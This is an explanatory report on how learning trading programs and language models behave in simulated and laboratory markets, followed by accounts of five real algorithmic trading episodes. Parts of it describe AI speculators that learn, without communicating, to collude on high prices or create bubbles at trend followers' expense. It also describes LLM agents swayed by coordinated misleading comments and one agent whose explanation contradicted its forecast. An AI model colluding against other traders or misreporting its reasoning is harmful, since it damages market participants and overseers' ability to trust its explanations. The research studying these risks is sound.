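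When there is a lot of noise, the programs can infer little from the price about what the others did, and they place smaller orders because of a bias in their learning. A large order sometimes loses money through bad luck. The program then lowers the Q-value of large orders and stops placing them, so it collects no new data that could correct the mistake. Similarly, a price that a program never tries keeps its Q-value of zero. After a lucky gain, the program keeps placing large orders and soon learns their true value. Errors from bad luck therefore last longer than errors from good luck. Goldstein calls the behaviour with little noise "artificial intelligence" and the behaviour with a lot of noise "artificial stupidity".

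Both reduce liquidity, the ease with which others can trade, and make prices less informative. In the forecasting markets discussed earlier, learners with the right formula could settle only at the rational expectations equilibrium, so convergence was desirable. Here the speculators may also settle on a stable strategy, but one that keeps the price at 64.5 when competition would take it to 66. A regulator who looked only for volatility would find nothing wrong. Margins at petrol stations could likewise stay too high without any unusual price movements.

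Goldstein argues that such experiments are a credible guide to real markets because programs, unlike people, do not know whether they are in a laboratory. That removes one source of doubt, but outcomes in the pricing experiments depended heavily on memory, gain and exploration, and outsiders do not know how trading firms set these. In wholesale markets, firms still use AI mostly to inform trades rather than make them, so the simulations describe what such programs could do more than what they are doing now.

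### Speculators that plan ahead

A basic Q-learner reacts to past results, while programs that plan can also anticipate how today's trades will change the conditions they face later. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, presents joint work with Goldstein and Ji on what such programs do in a market with positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs, who can bet against mispriced assets only up to a limit.

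Suppose good news raises the value of a share from 60 to 65. Competing speculators have no reason to buy above 65, but speculators that plan ahead might keep buying together until the price reaches 70. Trend followers see the rise and buy too, and the speculators profit at their expense by selling to them above 65 before the price falls back. The same scheme works in reverse after bad news, with a price that falls too far.

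Creating a bubble together is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion for two reasons. Once the price is far above the asset's value, each speculator wants to sell before the others do, which could end the scheme early. And if someone deviates before a large bubble has formed, the others have little ability to punish them. In the simulations, the programs overcame both problems with a more elaborate version of the price threshold, again without communicating. When trend followers traded strongly enough, the programs converged on creating bubbles and then selling together.

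The speculating programs in this market settle on a lasting strategy. But that strategy is to push the price away from its value and let it fall back, so the price keeps swinging after they have finished learning.

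## What happens when language models forecast and trade in laboratory markets?

A Q-learner starts with no information about its market and may need hundreds of thousands of periods to learn how to behave in it. A language model can already value a share and can start forecasting after a page of instructions, so researchers can put language models into markets that economists designed for people and compare their behavior directly with that of human participants.

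### How people forecast in the two example markets

The human benchmark comes from the Amsterdam experiment, in which Heemeijer and colleagues divided 78 people, mostly economics students, into six crop markets and seven asset markets. In the crop markets, where the feedback slope is −20/21, group members disagreed for several periods, and the price was already close to 60 by the time they agreed. In most of the asset markets, where the slope is +20/21, forecasts came together after a single period, but often on the wrong price. *Market Psychology, Animal Spirits and Reflexivity* (Hommes, 2013) shows one group that agreed on a price of about 30 within two or three periods. At that price, the error costs each member only about 4 percent of the maximum payment.

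Prices in most of the asset markets then swung slowly around 60, and the swings seemed to shrink over time. In two of the markets, prices hovered above 60 instead. A single odd forecast had little effect in a crop market, but it could set off new swings in an asset market, probably because the other participants took the resulting price change for a trend.

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report how strongly these participants followed trends. Trend strength, written k, is how much of the last price change a forecaster adds to the last price. It averaged 0.67 in the asset markets and zero in the crop markets. After a price rise of 3, the average asset forecaster therefore expected a further rise of about 2.

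### When trend followers destabilise a market

Whether trend following is dangerous depends on k and on how many traders do it. Suppose that a share of the traders follows the trend and the rest forecast 60. The gap between the price and 60 then follows

new gap = α × share × [last gap + k × (last gap − gap before last)]

where α is the feedback slope. To find out whether the gap grows, look for a path on which it changes by the same factor g every period. Substituting this into the equation gives

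g² − α × share × (1 + k) × g + α × share × k = 0

The equation has two solutions, and their product is α × share × k. If the product is above one, at least one solution is larger than one in size, so the gap grows. If the product is below one, both solutions are smaller than one in size, because α × share is also below one in this market, and the gap dies out. The market is therefore unstable when

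α × share × k > 1

The condition is the same if the remaining traders repeat the last price instead of forecasting 60. The table applies it to a market of six traders with a slope of +20/21, which corresponds to an interest rate of 5 percent.

| Trend followers among six traders | Trend strength above which the market is unstable |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 2.10 |
| 2 | 3.15 |
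| 1 | 6.30 |

If all six follow the trend, the price swings more and more widely around 60 when k is between 1.05 and about 1.56. When k is higher, the price keeps moving in one direction.

The human average of 0.67 is well inside the stable range. If everybody used it, the swings would shrink by about 20 percent per period and be hard to see after ten or fifteen periods. The swings in Amsterdam lasted longer. People differed from the average, and odd forecasts kept disturbing the price. Hommes adds that people switch to whichever forecasting rule has recently done well, and strong trend following does well while a price is moving steadily.

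In the crop market, trend following fails at a much lower strength than in the asset market. If everyone forecasts by adding even 3 percent of the last price change to the last price, the price zigzags more and more widely around 60 and the forecasts are badly wrong. In Hommes's simulations, agents therefore abandon trend-following rules in the crop market but keep using them in the asset market.

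The forecasting horizon matters too. In one of the earlier Amsterdam experiments, published by Hommes and three colleagues in 2008, today's price depends on forecasts of tomorrow's price, which participants make before they know today's. A participant who extends the latest trend in a straight line must add the last price change twice to the last known price, so k is 2. According to the table, the market is unstable once four of the six traders do this.

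Suppose the last three prices were 60.47, 63.49 and 67.47. The last rise was 3.98, so a straight line gives 75.43 two periods ahead. If all six traders forecast that, the next price is (75.43 + 3)/1.05 = 74.70. That is a rise of 7.2 instead of 4, and the traders now extend the steeper line. After eight periods the price reaches 955, the highest possible because the experiment caps forecasts at 1,000. The price then stops rising, so the traders no longer see a trend. The price slips, and they extend the fall.

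A longer horizon can also make a market more stable. *Are Long-Horizon Expectations (De-)Stabilizing?*, by Evans, Hommes and colleagues, presents a theory in which the price responds less to expectations when traders look further ahead, which should make it less volatile. Results from their laboratory markets were consistent with this.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the example markets

In the experiment by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, GPT-4 behaved much like people in the crop market, and the price reached 60 in 10 to 15 periods. With GPT-3.5 this took about 25 periods, and the price swings sometimes widened before they shrank. Both models tended to forecast that the last price would repeat, which in a crop market makes the price jump from one side of 60 to the other.

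In the asset market, GPT-4 soon settled slightly above 60, where the payment rule gives almost no reason to move. GPT-3.5 produced large, slow swings and did not settle within 50 periods. It followed trends more strongly than the average human, while GPT-4 followed them about as strongly. Neither model clearly followed trends in the crop market.

GPT-4 converged in both markets when it could see at least three of its earlier messages, which recorded its reasoning, but in neither when it could see only the latest one.

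The researchers also read the explanations the GPT-3.5 agents wrote as a bubble ended. At the turning point, one agent lowered its forecast by 2.5 while writing that it expected the price to rise further. Random variation in the model's answers probably produced the lower number. The lower forecast was enough to stop the rise, and the other agents eventually lowered theirs as the price fell. A regulator who relied on the agents' explanations would have missed the turning point.

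### Fifteen models in one asset market

Later models behave very differently from one another. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) recreated the asset experiment published in 2008, with 15 language models as the forecasters. Each market had six agents and ran for 50 periods. The agents knew that the share paid an average dividend of 3 per period and that savings earned 5 percent, so they could work out the fundamental price of 60. They did not know the price equation or how many other forecasters there were. They saw all past prices, their own forecasts and earnings, and their last two answers.

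Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental price, for at least three periods in a row. The table compares markets in which all six agents ran on the same model with the human groups from the original experiment. The last two columns cover only the runs with a bubble.

| Forecasters | Runs | Runs with a bubble | Average peak price | Periods from start to peak | Periods until price halved |
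|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMO 3 7B Think | 17 | 100% | 954 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3-mini | 6 | 100% | 913 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| o3 | 6 | 100% | 810 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| People | 6 | 83% | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 428 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| Seven other models | 6 to 20 each | 0% | 61 to 95 | | |
| GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash | 6 each | 0% | 60 to 61 | | |

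Four models produced a bubble in every run, ten in none, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B in some. The four models' bubbles grew about twice as fast as those of the human groups. In the straight-line example, the price takes ten periods to climb from 60 to its limit. With the four models it took seven or eight, so they were probably extending curves as well as straight lines.

The ten models without bubbles fall into two groups. GPT-5 Mini and the two Gemini models stayed at or very close to 60. The other seven, which include GPT-4.1, GPT-4o Mini and Google's Gemma 3, stayed well below the bubble threshold even though a statistical test found systematic errors in the forecasts of at least 79 percent of their agents.

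Some bubbles are compatible with rational expectations. Rational traders might hold an overpriced share if the gap between its price and fundamental value grows by exactly 5 percent per period, because the expected gain makes up for the interest lost on savings. Saxena and colleagues tested whether the bubbles grew faster than that. All of o3-mini's and Qwen3-32B's bubbles did, as did nearly all of Qwen3-14B's and most of OLMO 3 Think's, but only one of o3's six did.

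### Why some models produce bubbles

Saxena and colleagues found that the bubble-prone models had middling scores on three tests of science, mathematics and programming. These models also extrapolated strongly when shown the start of a rising price series. In the series from the earlier example, a forecaster who extends the straight line predicts 75.4, while one who assumes the rise will keep accelerating at the same rate predicts 78.3. Weaker models did not extrapolate strongly enough to start a bubble. The strongest models mostly calculated 60 and forecast that price.

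These are correlations across 15 models, but experiments with Qwen3-14B support them. Users can switch off the reasoning that this model writes before it answers. It produced a bubble in all 20 runs with reasoning on and in none of 40 with reasoning off. When the researchers kept reasoning off but asked it to model accelerating trends, for example with quadratic or exponential formulas, bubbles appeared in 52 percent of another 40 runs. Reasoning made this model better at extending a trend but did not make it recognise what the share was worth.

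The results changed little when Saxena and colleagues varied how random the answers were and how many earlier answers the agents saw. Qwen3-14B still produced a bubble in 56 of 58 runs, and Gemini 3 Flash always forecast 60.

### Mixing the models

Real markets would contain several models. Saxena and colleagues put six into one market and ran it 50 times, changing only the random seed. The models were Qwen3-14B, OLMO 3 Think, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini, Gemma 3 and a small version of DeepSeek's R1. Only the first two had produced bubbles in single-model markets.

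| What happened | Share of 50 runs |
|---|---|
| Bubble, with large swings in the first half only | 30% |
| Bubble, with large swings in the second half only | 12% |
| Bubble, with large swings in both halves | 10% |
| No bubble, but noticeable price movements | 18% |
| No bubble and a nearly constant price | 30% |

Bubbles formed in 52 percent of the runs, although two-thirds of the agents came from models that never produced one when trading only among themselves. In the 12 percent of runs with a late bubble, the first 25 periods were relatively calm, so even a long quiet stretch was a poor guide to what the same agents would do next. Making the models' answers less random did not make the market predictable. At the lowest randomness setting, 11 of 20 runs had a bubble.

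The trend-following condition suggests that the two bubble-prone models could not have produced a bubble alone. With two trend followers among six traders, the trend-following strength k must exceed 3.15, but extrapolating prices in a straight line gives a k of only 2. At that strength, at least two of the other four agents must also follow the trend.

This argument is incomplete because the condition assumes that forecasters respond only to the latest price change. Two agents who also extrapolate the acceleration of the price could start growing swings by themselves. But if the other four always forecast 60, the price cannot exceed 358, even when both trend followers forecast the maximum of 1,000. If only Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini always forecast 60, the limit is about 655, and Saxena and colleagues observed prices well above that. At least one of these two models must therefore have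 departed from the forecast it made among copies of itself.

### How two models adapted

To see how Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini adapt, Saxena and colleagues placed one agent running either model in a market with five Qwen3-14B agents. Five trend followers can destabilise the market with a k of only 1.26, so bubbles should form whatever the sixth agent does, and they formed in every run. Both models began by forecasting 60, which earns nothing once the price is seven units away, and both switched to following the trend.

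| Sixth agent | Its earnings per period | Average earnings of the Qwen agents | Periods from start to peak | Periods until price halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 535.5 | 387.9 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 405.8 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Another Qwen3-14B | | | 6.6 | 8.6 |

GPT-5 Mini was slow to rely entirely on the trend and at first combined it with its estimate of the fundamental price. It earned less than the Qwen agents around it, and its cautious forecasts slowed the bubble's rise.

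Gemini 3 Flash soon began to estimate the other agents' forecasts, work out the resulting price, and forecast that price. It earned 38 percent more than the Qwen agents. It also made the bubbles sharper than in a market of six Qwen agents, mainly because prices fell faster after the peak. The rise was only about half a period shorter.

Leaving 60 was sensible for both models because the best forecast depends on what everyone else expects. The most profitable adaptation also made the market more volatile, and an agent paid for accuracy has no reason to avoid this. Neither model adapted perfectly, since an agent that fully understood the Qwen agents would have earned close to 1,300 per period.

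### Did the models recognise the experiment?

The original paper appeared in 2008, so it may have been in the models' training data. To check, Saxena and colleagues searched the agents' explanations for words suggesting that they recognized the experiment. They also showed each model the instructions and asked which experiment they came from.

Four models, o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, named the correct paper. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not, but it gave the main result. The other ten showed no sign of recognising the experiment. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes used the price equation, which was not in the instructions.

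The three models that stayed near 60 were probably not recalling the answer, although all three are among the five that showed signs of recognition. The paper's main result is that people produce bubbles, so a model that copied it would have forecast rising prices, and any model can get 60 by dividing 3 by 0.05. The models that showed signs of recognition also behaved differently from one another, since o3 produced a bubble every time and GPT-4.1 never did. None of the models gave the bubbles' actual peak of nearly 1,000, and most guessed between 100 and 300.

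The results for Gemini 3 Flash among the Qwen agents are more doubtful. Information about how forecasts determine the price is an advantage there, and the Qwen agents lacked it. Part of Gemini's higher earnings may therefore come from recall of this experiment, so it might earn less in an unfamiliar market. The models that produced the fastest bubbles, Qwen3-14B and OLMO 3 Think, showed no sign of having been trained on the paper.

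### The version of the model and the design of the market

Other researchers have used a market in which agents place orders to buy and sell. Each period, a share pays 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability and cash earns 5 percent. The organisers buy back every share for 14 at the end. The share is therefore worth 14 throughout. Agents also forecast prices, but their orders set the price.

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran this market with six models, using 20 copies of one model in each market. They measured mispricing as the average squared difference between the price and 14. It ranged from 0.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 26 for GPT-3.5, compared with 430 for the average price in their human markets. They concluded that language models price shares much more rationally than people do. But when they mixed all six models in one market, one of three runs produced a bubble,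 though a smaller one than people typically produce.

*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) tested 14 models in almost the same market and found much larger differences, some of them between versions of the same model. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had a mispricing of 113.8, meaning the price was typically about 11 away from its true value of 14, while Llama 3.3 70B had a mispricing of 0.05. Gemini 2.0 Flash had 49.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had 0.25. An update that looks minor can therefore turn a calm market into a volatile one, or the reverse. Newer models are not always calmer, since in Saxena and colleagues' market Qwen2.5-7B never produced a bubble and the later Qwen3-14B always did.

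A model's behaviour also depends on the market, so a model that behaves well in one laboratory market may not do so in another. GPT-4o Mini was among the worst models in Ouyang and Sui's market, with a mispricing of 106, but it never produced a bubble in Saxena and colleagues' market, where its average peak price was 95.

Ouyang and Sui also let two models share a market, with 12 agents each. In some pairs, mispricing fell between the levels the two models produced separately. For example, pairing GPT-4o Mini with DeepSeek V3, which priced the share almost perfectly on its own, gave much less mispricing than GPT-4o Mini alone. In other pairs, the bubble-prone model pulled the price almost as far from 14 as it had alone. Together with Saxena and colleagues' results, this suggests that adding a well-behaved model to a market may help but doesn't guarantee stability.

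Across the models, agents expected recent price changes to continue, especially over longer horizons. After a 10 percent rise in the last period, they raised their forecast return by about 1.2 percentage points for the current period and about 6 points over the next ten periods. They also acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors usually do, which strengthens the feedback from expectations to prices.

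Prompting agents to avoid particular biases made the bubbles smaller, and encouraging those biases made them larger. But Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found in *Extrapolation and Miscalibration in LLM Stock Return Forecasts* that models forecasting individual stock returns extrapolated trends too much, and that prompting did little to correct this. Both findings can hold, because a prompt may restrain what agents do in a market without removing the tendency from their forecasts.

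### Better prices and shared mistakes

When many traders make independent mistakes, the mistakes largely cancel out. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds for language models in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven models the same 64 market descriptions and asked each how much it would trade. They then removed the part of each order that the gap between price and true value could explain, and compared what was left.

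The remaining parts were correlated, more strongly between more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. The variance of one model's remaining trades was 0.021, and averaging over any number of models could not reduce it below about 0.010. A market with a hundred such models would therefore be barely steadier than one with ten. The evidence is limited because all 21 pairs that Ross and colleagues compared come from the same seven models.

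They then simulated a market in which the true value of a share jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Agents saw a noisy estimate of the true value, and the price moved with their net orders. As language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely. When all the traders were language models, the average error was 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini, the least capable of the three, did best because it traded most aggressively when the price was wrong.

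In another version of the market, all agents read eight comments in every round claiming that the estimate of the true value was 25 to 30 percent too high. The more language models there were, the further the price now moved from the true value. When they made up the whole market, the pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Only 42 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders moved the price in the right direction, compared with 100 percent when the comments were harmless.

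This test is extreme, since real news is rarely unanimous and the comments told agents to trade on the lower value. But it shows that the same agreement between models can help or harm a market. In this market, the agents get an estimate of the value from outside, so acting on it together moves the price towards that value. In Saxena and colleagues' market, most of the new information each period is the price itself, which the agents' own forecasts produced.

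### Tests of newer models

The newest models in the forecasting markets were Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, and Google and OpenAI have both released stronger models since. Published tests of those later models use other kinds of market.

In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both post offers and trade when their offers meet. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers each knew only their own limit price. In equilibrium, six units change hands at $2. Vernon Smith showed in 1962 that people get close to equilibrium within a few rounds.

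No model fully reached the competitive equilibrium. In the fifth and last round, the smallest model, GPT-5.4 mini, realised 91 percent of the possible gains from trade, compared with 72 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 67 percent for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 mini's prices were still spread about three times as widely around $2 as those in Smith's experiment. GPT-5.4 agents often improved their offers by one cent at a time without ever agreeing on a price, so many profitable trades did not happen. This market can fail even without expectations feedback, because its agents bargain too hard.

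The most recent test is closer to the crop market, because agents do badly when they all act alike. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) used the minority game, in which an odd number of players repeatedly choose between two sides and those on the less crowded side win. They mixed Gemini 3.1 Pro with the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in groups of 11.

Suppose each weaker agent picks side A with probability 0.6, and each stronger agent notices this and picks side B with probability 0.8. On average, a weaker agent adds a net 0.2 votes to side A and a stronger one adds a net 0.6 votes to side B, so the sides balance when a quarter of the agents are strong. Above that share, the strong agents make side B the crowded one and lose.

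In the experiment, a single Gemini 3.1 Pro agent had a small and uncertain advantage, two or three had none, and six did worse than the Flash-Lite agents. The advantage disappeared at a Pro share of about 0.13, close to the 0.14 that Chong and colleagues had calculated from the agents' behaviour, although with so few players the prediction could have been from 0.07 to 0.25. Simulated agents that shared a rule but ignored the crowd produced the same reversal, so the Pro agents may have lost simply because they acted alike.

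Chong and colleagues then gave every agent a private random number in each round, which it could use to choose differently from its copies. The Pro agents' choices became less similar at two of the three shares where the researchers could compare them, but their advantage did not return. In the logs, few of the choices followed the number.

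## What do algorithmic trading episodes show?

Researchers can read every forecast an agent makes in a laboratory market, but in real markets they usually see only prices. Regulators, central banks and economists have still reconstructed, in some detail, five episodes in which automated trading helped push prices far from their earlier levels. Prices mostly returned within minutes or days. All five episodes happened before brokers such as Robinhood offered AI agents to their customers, so they are evidence about trading programs in general. The important question for this report is whether those programs were learning or following fixed rules.

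### August 2007: funds that owned the same shares

In the second week of August 2007, some of the world's most successful hedge funds suffered record losses. A week later, newspapers reported losses of 5 to 30 percent for the month so far. These funds used computer models to choose hundreds of shares to buy and hundreds to sell short, that is, to sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. Because the two halves balance, a rise or fall in the whole market should barely affect such a fund. The US market rose on 7 and 8 August, while the funds were losing heavily.

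Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple rule similar to the funds' strategies. Each day, the rule buys shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. It lost 6.85 percent between 7 and 9 August and regained 5.92 percent on the 10th. Over the week, including a small gain on the Monday, it lost only 0.43 percent.

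Khandani and Lo infer that at least one large fund had to raise cash quickly, perhaps because of losses on credit investments, and closed out its whole portfolio of shares. Its sales pushed down shares that similar funds also owned, and its purchases pushed up shares that those funds had sold short. The similar funds lost money and cut their own positions, which moved prices further.

Leverage, or investing borrowed money on top of one's own, strengthens this loop. A fund that ran the simulated rule at four times its capital would have lost about 27 percent of that capital in three days. It would have had to shrink its positions by the same proportion to keep its leverage at four. Prices reversed on the 10th, apparently because the forced selling had finished, and funds that had cut their positions while they were losing money missed part of the rebound.

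In a second paper with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades to date the selling. Their simulations point to a short wave on the morning of 1 August and a longer one on the morning of the 6th. They also found signs that market makers began pulling back on the 8th, which left fewer buyers to absorb the sales.

The simulated rule never learns, yet its losses and gains follow the same pattern as the funds', so learning is not needed to explain that week. But learning may help explain why the funds were so exposed. Before trading costs, the rule's average profit fell from 1.38 percent a day in 1995 to 0.13 percent in 2007 as competition grew, and funds borrowed more to keep their returns up. In August 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was collapsing, the same rule had shown no sign of stress. Over the following nine years, many managers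 adapted to what earned money and ended up with similar portfolios and more debt.

### May 2010: a program that counted volume

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. According to the regulators' account, quoted by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues in *The Flash Crash*, the program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

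High-frequency traders, who use software to buy and sell within very short periods, were among the first buyers. But they and the other short-term middlemen never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, less than a tenth of what the program had to sell. They soon began trading the contracts among themselves. According to regulators' figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, 49 percent of all volume, while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

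The selling program counted all of this as volume. About 55,000 contracts traded in those 14 seconds, and 9 percent of that is about 5,000, or 25 times what the high-frequency traders had absorbed. The rule therefore called for faster selling when almost nobody wanted to buy. By 2:45, buyers' standing orders had fallen to less than 1 percent of their morning level, and the futures price was down about 5 percent.

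The exchange's systems then automatically paused trading for five seconds, as they do when a chain of orders threatens to push the price too far. Traders could still enter orders during the pause, and the price began to recover soon after it ended. By then the program had sold only about 35,000 of its contracts. By 3:08 the futures price was almost back to where it had started. Five seconds is too short for the value of 500 companies to change, so the pause probably worked by giving buyers time to return.

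Kirilenko and colleagues had confidential records of every account for the day of the crash and the three days before. They compared, second by second, how high-frequency traders' holdings moved with the price, and found the same pattern during the crash as on the earlier days. Programs with fixed rules would behave this way, but so would programs that learn over weeks, because four days of data would be too short to show the change.

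### October 2014: twelve minutes in US government bonds

The US government bond market is the largest and most active of its kind. On 15 October 2014, the yield on the ten-year bond, which falls when the price rises, dropped from 2.02 to 1.86 percent in about six minutes, then rose back to 1.99 percent over the next five. The official reconstruction, *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), by the U.S. Treasury, Federal Reserve, New York Fed, SEC and CFTC, used records that identified individual firms on the main trading platforms.

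Retail sales figures released at 8:30 that morning were slightly weak. The staff calculated that a surprise of that size would normally lower the yield by 0.02 percentage points, but it fell by 0.11 within 25 minutes. Over the next hour, firms reduced the number of bonds they were offering to buy or sell at each price. When the sudden swing began at 9:33, without any news, these standing orders were at about a fifth of their average for the year. The market could therefore absorb little buying or selling, even though trading volume was six to ten times its usual level.

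Automated trading firms accounted for almost three-quarters of trading in the ten-year bond as the price rose. Some of their programs kept offering bonds for sale, and others bought aggressively. Most of the purchases added to positions that the buying programs already had, rather than hedging what the sellers had sold, so these programs were in effect following the trend. Banks, which normally also supply bonds, withdrew their offers for short periods.

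The price stopped rising and began to fall at about 9:39, when a group of large sell orders for 30-year bond futures became visible. Traders on that exchange can see only the ten nearest price levels on each side, so orders placed earlier appeared once the price rose close to them. Most of the large orders never traded. The staff say only that the orders appeared at the same time as the reversal, and they found no single cause for the rise or the reversal.

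The records show the programs' orders and trades, but not whether a program bought because it had a fixed rule to follow rising prices or because it had just learned that following them was profitable.

### October 2016: the pound before breakfast

In the first hours of Asian trading on 7 October 2016, the pound fell by about 9 percent against the dollar. The fall and recovery took a few minutes in total, according to the Irish Times' *What caused October's sterling flash crash?* The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, blamed several factors in its *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017), including that few people were trading at that hour and some traders had to sell pounds to hedge options. Stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price reaches a preset level, also added to the selling as the pound fell.

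Hedging can create the same kind of loop. To stay covered, a bank that has sold options that pay out when the pound falls has to sell more pounds the further the pound falls. Like a stop-loss order, this hedging rule triggers new sales when the price drops, whatever the trader expects the pound to do next.

Staff on duty also had less expertise in which trading algorithms suited such conditions, which appears to have made sterling's fall worse. Chris Salmon said in a 2017 Bank of England speech, *Market Functioning*, that both human and automated traders withdrew when volatility rose unexpectedly. Later Bank research, reported in Central Banking's *BoE paper scrutinises 2016 sterling flash crash*, found that the trades were mostly small but very numerous, and that the last part of the fall was particularly unusual.

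### August 2024: a fear gauge that frightened traders

The fifth episode began with modest news. The Bank of Japan had raised interest rates, and on Friday 2 August 2024 the US published somewhat disappointing employment figures. The following Monday, TOPIX, a broad index of Japanese shares, fell 12 percent. In *The market turbulence and carry trade unwind of August 2024*, Aquilina, Lombardi and colleagues (2024) attribute the size of the fall mainly to investors who had borrowed heavily during a long calm period.

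Many investors had borrowed yen at low interest rates to buy assets that paid more elsewhere, a strategy called the carry trade. It earns small, steady profits until the yen rises or markets become volatile. When both happened, lenders and exchanges demanded more cash as security (a margin call), and investors sold assets to raise it. The Japanese clearing house also raised the initial security it required on purchases of share index futures by 60 to 80 percent. An investor with no spare cash would have had to cut its futures position by 38 to 44 percent, even before any losses.

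Markets calmed down without official intervention. By Friday the S&P 500 had recovered all its losses since Monday, and TOPIX had recovered most of its losses.

In this episode, a measure of risk also rose partly because of how it is calculated. The VIX is an index of how volatile investors expect US shares to be, based on option prices. On the Monday, it rose by 180 percent to almost 66 before the US market opened, its largest one-day jump ever. Todorov and Vilkov (2024), in *Anatomy of the VIX spike in August 2024*, point out that the index uses the prices dealers quote, whether or not anybody trades at them. If a dealer offers to buy an option at 1 and sell it at 2, the midpoint is 1.5. If the dealer becomes nervous and raises only the selling price to 5, the midpoint doubles to 3 without any trade. Todorov and Vilkov conclude that wider gaps between dealers' buying and selling prices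 probably played a key role in the jump.

Cboe, the exchange company that runs the VIX, disagreed. In BNN Bloomberg's *Wall Street's fear gauge spike isn't that surprising in panicked market* (2024), one of its executives noted that futures on the S&P 500 had dropped 4.5 percent, which corresponds to an annual volatility of 70 percent. But that holds only if every day is as bad as that one, and the VIX covers the next 30 days. VIX futures rose by only about 5 points while the index rose by 42, so traders expected the index to fall back soon. That expectation fits Todorov and Vilkov's explanation better.

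The distinction matters because the VIX influenced traders' decisions. Aquilina and colleagues describe investors responding to its rise by selling assets or buying options and VIX futures for protection, which pushed the index up further. An estimate of risk can therefore help create the risk it measures, and some funds base their whole trading rule on such an estimate.

### Volatility targeting as constant-gain learning

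A volatility-targeting fund owns fewer shares when prices have recently been volatile and more when they have been calm. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, cites an estimate that investors manage up to $2 trillion in ways that take volatility into account. To estimate volatility, many risk models use a weighted average of past squared returns, with a decay factor of 0.94 that Kohli traces to a 1996 document by J.P. Morgan and Reuters:

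new variance = 0.94 × old variance + 0.06 × (latest return)²

Rearranged, this is the constant-gain rule:

new variance = old variance + 0.06 × [(latest return)² − old variance]

The gain is 0.06, and with daily data an observation loses half its weight in about 11 trading days. The fund is therefore a constant-gain learner that uses a fixed formula to update its belief about risk, not about the price.

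Suppose the fund wants a daily risk of 1 percent and estimates that shares typically move by that much a day, so it invests all of its capital in them. The market then falls by 4 percent in one day. The squared return is 16, so the new variance estimate is 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 16 = 1.90, and the estimated daily volatility is its square root, 1.38 percent. To get back to a risk of 1 percent, the fund can keep only 1/1.38, or about 73 percent, of its capital in shares. It has to sell about 27 percent of them, whatever it thinks they are worth.

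If the market had fallen 12 percent in a day, as TOPIX did, the fund with a gain of 0.06 would have sold about two-thirds of its shares. With a gain of 0.01, it would have sold only 7 percent.

Other funds with the same rule get the same signal on the same day. The table shows how their sales affect the price, assuming that there is no further news and that selling 1 percent of all the shares in the market lowers the price by 1 percent. The funds calculate their new positions after each day's close and trade the next day.

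| Share of the market that the funds own | Price change on day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Largest total fall, including the first 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.4% | 0.0% | +0.1% | 5.3% |
| 10% | −2.7% | −0.5% | +0.2% | 7.1% |
| 20% | −5.5% | −3.8% | −0.7% | 13.3% |

If sales move the price twice as far, the funds need to own only half as much of the market for roughly the same result.

The funds stop selling because their volatility estimates catch up with the market. A fund cuts its position again only if the latest move is larger than the volatility it already expects. After the first fall, that takes a move of more than about 1.4 percent, and funds that own 5 percent of the market cause slightly less than that. With 20 percent, their sales cause two more days of larger-than-expected falls before the estimates are high enough to stop the selling.

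Once the market is calm, the estimate falls slowly. If daily moves return to 1 percent, the fund in the example still has only about 83 percent of its capital in shares after 11 trading days. In August 2024 the US market had regained the week's losses by that Friday, so a fund with this rule would have sold shares as prices fell and bought most of them back at higher prices.

The same rule makes funds buy more after a long calm period, so it can also feed a boom, as in the model by Branch and Evans. Volatility targeting is one demonstrated case of a standard learning rule driving real trades. How much it contributed to any of the five episodes is unknown, because the funds do not publish daily positions.

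### What the episodes prove

All five episodes involved positive feedback, but that feedback did not require anyone to forecast prices. A fund that faced a margin call in August 2007 had to sell even if its manager was certain that prices would rebound. The May 2010 program did not forecast prices. Learning theory does not describe traders whose lenders or rules force them to sell.

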